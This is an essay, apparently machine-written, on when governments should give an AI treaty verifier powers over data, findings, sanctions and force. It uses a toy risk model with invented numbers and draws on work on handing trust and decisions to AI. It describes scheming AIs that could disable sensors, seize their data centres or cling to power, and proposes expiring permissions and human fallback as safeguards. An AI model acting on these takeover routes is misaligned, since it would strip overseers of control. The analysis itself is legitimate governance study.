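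Some terms would remain in force even after everyone realised they were wrong. *freeing thucydides* notes that a settlement between AI systems could cover cultural change and competition between ideas as well as weapons, if the parties wanted that. Two governments might agree to ban campaigns against either government's political system. An enforcer that nobody could overrule would still apply that ban to people born two centuries later.

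An early disaster also removes any chance that the problem would have solved itself. Within another six months, the leading AI project might have stalled, or frightened governments might have agreed to slow down.

### When the handover comes too late

If one side gains a decisive lead before the verifier is ready, it may no longer need an agreement. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that a state that breaks a treaty mainly loses trade and military cooperation. Its example is a ceasefire in which Ukraine gives up territory without security guarantees, which would leave Russia free to take a little more every few years. A state with superintelligence might not need the trade or the cooperation, and would then have little reason to accept treaty terms that restrained it.

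A late handover may also come after dangerous capabilities have spread too far to contain. If a company publishes a model that can help design a pandemic virus, a verifier that starts work the following month cannot recall the copies, even if it inspects every large data centre perfectly.

War could also come first. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the forecast behind MAIM that states would use force to stop a rival's project. If they did, the engineers meant to build a shared verifier would be working for countries at war.

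*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft treaty, lists first strikes, cyberattacks, new biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power among the dangers of advanced AI. It describes these as dangers humanity could probably survive, and permanent loss of control to AI as greater and less reversible. That is a reason to fear arming an AI too early more than waiting too long. But humanity could also lose control while waiting, if somebody else builds an uncontrolled superintelligence.

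Delay can even make the eventual handover riskier, because a verifier that must keep up with better-equipped cheats needs more testing when there is less time to do it.

Waiting can also fail politically. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), lists ways a pause in AI development could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, where outsiders see less of it. A temporary pause could also become permanent without anyone formally deciding it should.

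### A simple model of when to hand over

A simple model can show how these dangers trade off. It is this reference's own illustration, and all of its numbers are invented. Let p0 be the chance that a verifier would prove disastrously flawed if governments gave it full authority today. Testing and repair reduce this chance at a rate k, so after t years it is p0·e^(−kt). Each year of waiting also carries a risk h of a disaster that a working verifier would have prevented. The total risk is approximately

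p0·e^(−kt) + ht.

The first part falls quickly at first and then more slowly, while the second grows steadily. Waiting pays as long as it reduces the first part faster than it adds to the second. The total is lowest at

t* = (1/k) · ln(k·p0/h).

Suppose p0 is 0.3 and k is 0.5. If h is 0.03, the best time to hand over is after about 3.2 years. By then the chance of a disastrous flaw has fallen from 30 to 6 per cent, and waiting has added almost 10 percentage points, for a total risk of about 16 per cent. If h is 0.1, the best wait is only 0.8 years and the total risk is about 28 per cent, barely better than handing over at once. If h exceeds 0.15, it is best to hand over at once, because even on the first day testing removes less risk than waiting adds.

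Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) applies similar reasoning to when to launch a superintelligence that could protect people from other dangers. In one example, humanity faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and the risk from launching falls by 10 per cent a year. The highest launch risk worth accepting is then about 1 per cent. But under the same formula, a government that feared a 1 per cent yearly chance of its own destruction would accept a launch risk of about 9 per cent.

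Leaders who care mainly about their own survival may therefore act sooner than is good for everyone else. Binder adds that publishing a safety technique could increase the danger. If a new method cut the launch risk from 30 to 8 per cent, the frightened government in this example would launch, although humanity would do better to wait.

The formula for t* assumes that the verifier removes all of the yearly risk, h. If some of the danger comes from people it can't inspect, it removes only a fraction e of that risk. Waiting then gives up less protection, so e·h replaces h in the formula. With h at 0.03 and e at 0.5, the best wait rises to about 4.6 years.

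| Yearly risk without a verifier (h) | Share a working verifier removes (e) | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | All | 3.2 years |
| 0.10 | All | 0.8 years |
| More than 0.15 | All | None |
| 0.03 | Half | 4.6 years |
| 0.06 | Half | 3.2 years |

Diffusion makes waiting more dangerous and reduces how much risk a late verifier can remove. In the last row, the yearly risk has doubled and the verifier removes only half of it. The effects of these two changes on the best handover date cancel out, so the date is the same as in the first row. But the combined chance of disaster over ten years rises from about 15 per cent to about 37 per cent.

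The share of the risk that a verifier can remove may also shrink while governments wait. Suppose a verifier that started today could remove the whole risk of 0.03 a year, but each year of delay puts another tenth of that risk permanently beyond its reach, because developers publish models that nobody can recall. Over the ten years after the handover, that tenth adds 0.1 × 0.03 × 10 = 0.03, as much as the year of waiting itself. This doubles the risk added by each year of delay and cuts the best wait from 3.2 years to 1.8.

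The spread of dangerous AI capabilities is a reason to hurry only if using the verifier sooner could prevent it. Governments lose less by testing the verifier for longer once a dangerous model is public than they do while a treaty could still keep the model inside a laboratory.

### Unknown risks and uneven progress

Nobody knows the values of these inputs, and the best waiting time depends heavily on them. With p0 at 0.3 and h at 0.03, the best wait is zero when k is 0.1, peaks at 3.7 years when k is about 0.27, and falls to 1.5 years when k is 2. The wait is longest at intermediate speeds of testing because fast testing soon leaves little to gain, while very slow testing achieves too little to justify waiting. Bostrom finds the same pattern for superintelligence.

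Under the formula, governments should arm an AI immediately if nobody knows how to test it. This strange result arises only because the formula includes no other way to reduce the yearly risk. In practice, governments could use human inspectors, slow AI development or improve their defences. If such measures cut h from 0.1 to 0.03, the lowest total risk would fall from about 28 to 16 per cent, and governments would have more than two extra years for testing.

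The yearly risk will also change over time. If it starts at 0.03 and doubles every year, the best time to hand over is after about 1.3 years. A government that sees the danger growing may try to speed up testing, but rushed engineers could overlook flaws. If haste halved k to 0.25 while h stayed at 0.03, it would lengthen the best wait to 3.7 years and raise the total risk to 23 per cent.

The formula also treats every disaster as equally bad. If a flawed enforcer did three times as much harm as the disasters it was meant to prevent, the best wait would rise from 3.2 to 5.4 years. People who share MIRI's view that losing control to AI would be irreversible might use a much higher multiple.

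Safety is unlikely to improve as smoothly as the formula assumes. Bostrom expects moderate progress before the final system exists, then very productive weeks or months once researchers can study it. Fast progress might continue for about another year before slowing down. He recommends going "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which for a verifier would mean building the actual system early and testing it for a while before giving it authority. But doubling the number of clean trials only halves the failure rate they can rule out, so the last part of the risk may fall much more slowly than the formula predicts.

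Bostrom's waiting times do not apply to treaties. He counts only the interests of people alive today, most of whom will die of disease or old age without superintelligence. In his simplest calculation, they have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it. Launching it therefore raises their life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds about 97 per cent. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept far less risk. The online introduction to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* advises readers not to fixate on the paper's numbers.

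His analysis of testing is more useful here. In one version of his model, nobody knows whether the first system's chance of causing a catastrophe is 1 per cent, 99 per cent or one of five values in between. Researchers run a new test each time safety work cuts the risk by another fifth, and a riskier system is more likely to fail each test. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than set a date in advance.

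These tests are better at exposing terrible systems than at comparing decent ones. Suppose a verifier is equally likely to have a 10 or an 80 per cent chance of failing each test. If it passes three in a row, the chance that it is the worse kind drops from 50 to about 1 per cent. But if the two possibilities are 10 and 20 per cent, three passes only lower that chance to about 41 per cent. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if leaders are willing to change their decisions based on the results.

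### Trust too early, decisions too late

Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's forecast that most leaders of powerful AI programmes will trust AI systems too early and hand over decisions to them too late. Companies and politicians may let AI systems work inside the military and automate AI research even when the evidence cannot rule out scheming. The same leaders may insist on approving the systems' decisions long after the point where human approval mostly slows things down.

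Handing over some powers too early and others too late could produce a "worst of both worlds". AI systems would control their own data centres and be free to improve themselves, so they could take over if they wanted to. Yet the world would still suffer from problems that they could solve with more authority. In a treaty agency, the AI might maintain every sensor and have the access to disable them all, while a committee took six weeks to approve each finding. That delay could give a covert project time to finish, and the committee's approval process wouldn't protect anyone from a hostile AI.

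The AI Futures Project is not confident about this forecast, which rests on judgement rather than a record of past handovers. It also accepts that a long gap between the two handoffs could be sensible. A charity's board might trust a candidate for chief executive to be honest and obey orders, but still reject them because their values or appetite for risk differed from its own. Similarly, an AI could be safe to trust with the sensors but still be a poor judge of when to risk a war.

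One commenter, Onni, objected that both terms are vague and hard to test. If several AI systems watch each other, people might say either that they have not handed over trust or that they have handed it to the whole group. In the same discussion, a critic pointed out that a company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, yet nobody would say the shareholders had at some moment "handed off trust" to them. The critic also doubted that any leader would make a decision that felt like handing over trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how far power is concentrated in one AI. The proposal's defender denied that the terms were unfalsifiable but agreed that they should be easier to measure.

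The objection weakens the forecast's dates, but it also suggests how leaders could trust an AI too early without noticing. An agency might let an AI repair one sensor's software, then the software for a hundred sensors, and then the system that checks the repairs, without any single contract looking like a historic decision. The parties could guard against this by listing in advance the kinds of access that need both governments' approval.

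Control over decisions can also shift without any formal change. A child king may sign every law while his chief minister decides whether the kingdom goes to war. Another commenter suggested the term "epistemic handoff" for a president who makes every decision but relies on an AI's briefings. By that standard, leaders might hand over decisions much earlier than their official procedures suggest, and the second half of the forecast could be wrong.

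Kokotajlo and a co-author of Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI have also discussed how much trust is enough for a handover. Kokotajlo's essay suggests, as a first approximation, handing over trust only to trustworthy AIs. The co-author replied that handing over may be right despite a serious chance that the AIs are scheming, if the alternatives are worse. For handing over decisions, the co-author thought that a lack of wisdom or of real effort on tasks nobody can check might be a bigger obstacle than a desire for power. Kokotajlo answered that people should not treat handing trust to untrustworthy AIs as normal just because it will probably happen, but he accepted that the alternatives might be worse and saw little real disagreement.

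This is the trade-off between p0 and h again. A leader who believes war is close can justify arming an AI with an alarming chance of failure, and one who wants to arm it for other reasons can exaggerate the danger of war. Both governments would need to agree on the evidence for h and on the evidence that the verifier works.

Forethought has published a broader argument for handing over decisions. In response to the worry that this would disenfranchise people, Forethought claims that the default course would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. Even if that is right, a treaty verifier needs the consent of the states it judges, and a government that feels disenfranchised may leave the treaty.

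### Handing authority back

An AI system might also return the authority it receives. It could conclude that people had overestimated the outside danger, or that too few of them had agreed to the handover. It might have finished a limited job, such as supervising the destruction of a class of weapons. It could find that its next task required a more capable successor that it could not make trustworthy. Even a misaligned AI might reliably report its misalignment and step down.

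These possibilities offer some protection against an honest mistake, but much less against a scheming AI, which would have a strong reason to keep its power. Current models also can't simply read their own parameters to discover what they want. A treaty should therefore not rely on the AI to decide when the AI's authority ends. The AI's permissions could expire every six months unless both governments renewed them, though either government could then remove a working verifier by refusing to renew.

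People would also need to be able to take the work back from the AI. If inspectors spend ten years approving an AI's reports, they may forget how to run an investigation themselves while still sounding competent. The better the AI performs, the less anyone will notice this loss, and the more wasteful human inspectors will seem. To keep inspectors in practice, an agency could require them to handle a tenth of its cases from start to finish without AI.

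Returning weapons would be harder than returning paperwork. If an enforcer gave up its missiles, the former rivals would face Powell's commitment problem again, and whoever could rearm first would have an advantage. Negotiators would have to specify in the treaty who would receive which weapons and in what order, without knowing which side would be stronger when the weapons were returned.

### Powers that are cheap to take back

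Governments do not have to give the verifier all its powers at once. The table applies the same model to the five steps on the ladder of authority, again with invented numbers and with h at 0.03. For each step, it compares the extra harm a flawed system could do with the extra protection a working one would add.

| Power | Harm if the system is flawed (armed enforcer = 100) | Yearly risk removed by this and earlier powers | Best time to grant it |
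|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse data | 1 | 10% | Now |
| Issue findings | 4 | 30% | Now |
| Adjudicate disputes | 20 | 50% | After 2.8 years |
| Trigger sanctions | 50 | 70% | After 4.0 years |
| Hold force | 100 | 100% | After 4.2 years |

Granting the first two powers immediately removes some of the danger, which makes it worth waiting 4.2 years instead of 3.2 to grant the last one. The extra year can be used to test the system. The order in which the powers are granted is more informative than the dates, but it would change if data analysis removed much less of the risk than the table assumes.

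Simpler systems can also handle the powers that are handed over early. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a full handover under Plan A would need AIs that can automate both AI research and continuing safety work. If AI remained relatively bad at research that is hard to check, the first system to qualify might already be able to speed up AI development enormously. A system that sorts electricity readings needs far less ability.

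Letting the AI analyze data and issue findings early is worthwhile only if both are easy to reverse. Human inspectors should keep the original data and be able to examine it without the AI. Governments should not scrap weapons or dismiss staff based on its findings alone. The AI should also have no power to change the sensors or the software that checks it. Otherwise it could do far more harm than expected from its official role.

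The AI could also issue advisory rulings early, in disputes that human arbitrators were deciding too, so that both governments could compare the results before agreeing to be bound by the AI's rulings. Sanctions might start with a freeze on a single suspicious site, which would end after three days unless a joint human panel confirmed it. If the site held 1 per cent of a state's chips, the state would lose the equivalent of 0.03 days of its total computing power to a false alarm, compared with nine days under the automatic penalty described earlier. Three days could still matter during a crisis, so governments would need to practise the panel's procedure in advance.

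There is no similar compromise on the use of force. If either government could disarm the enforcer, it would give the weaker side little protection. If neither could, a mistake might be permanent. Governments could study the enforcer's record with the lower powers before making that choice, but those powers would not stop a state about to gain a decisive lead.
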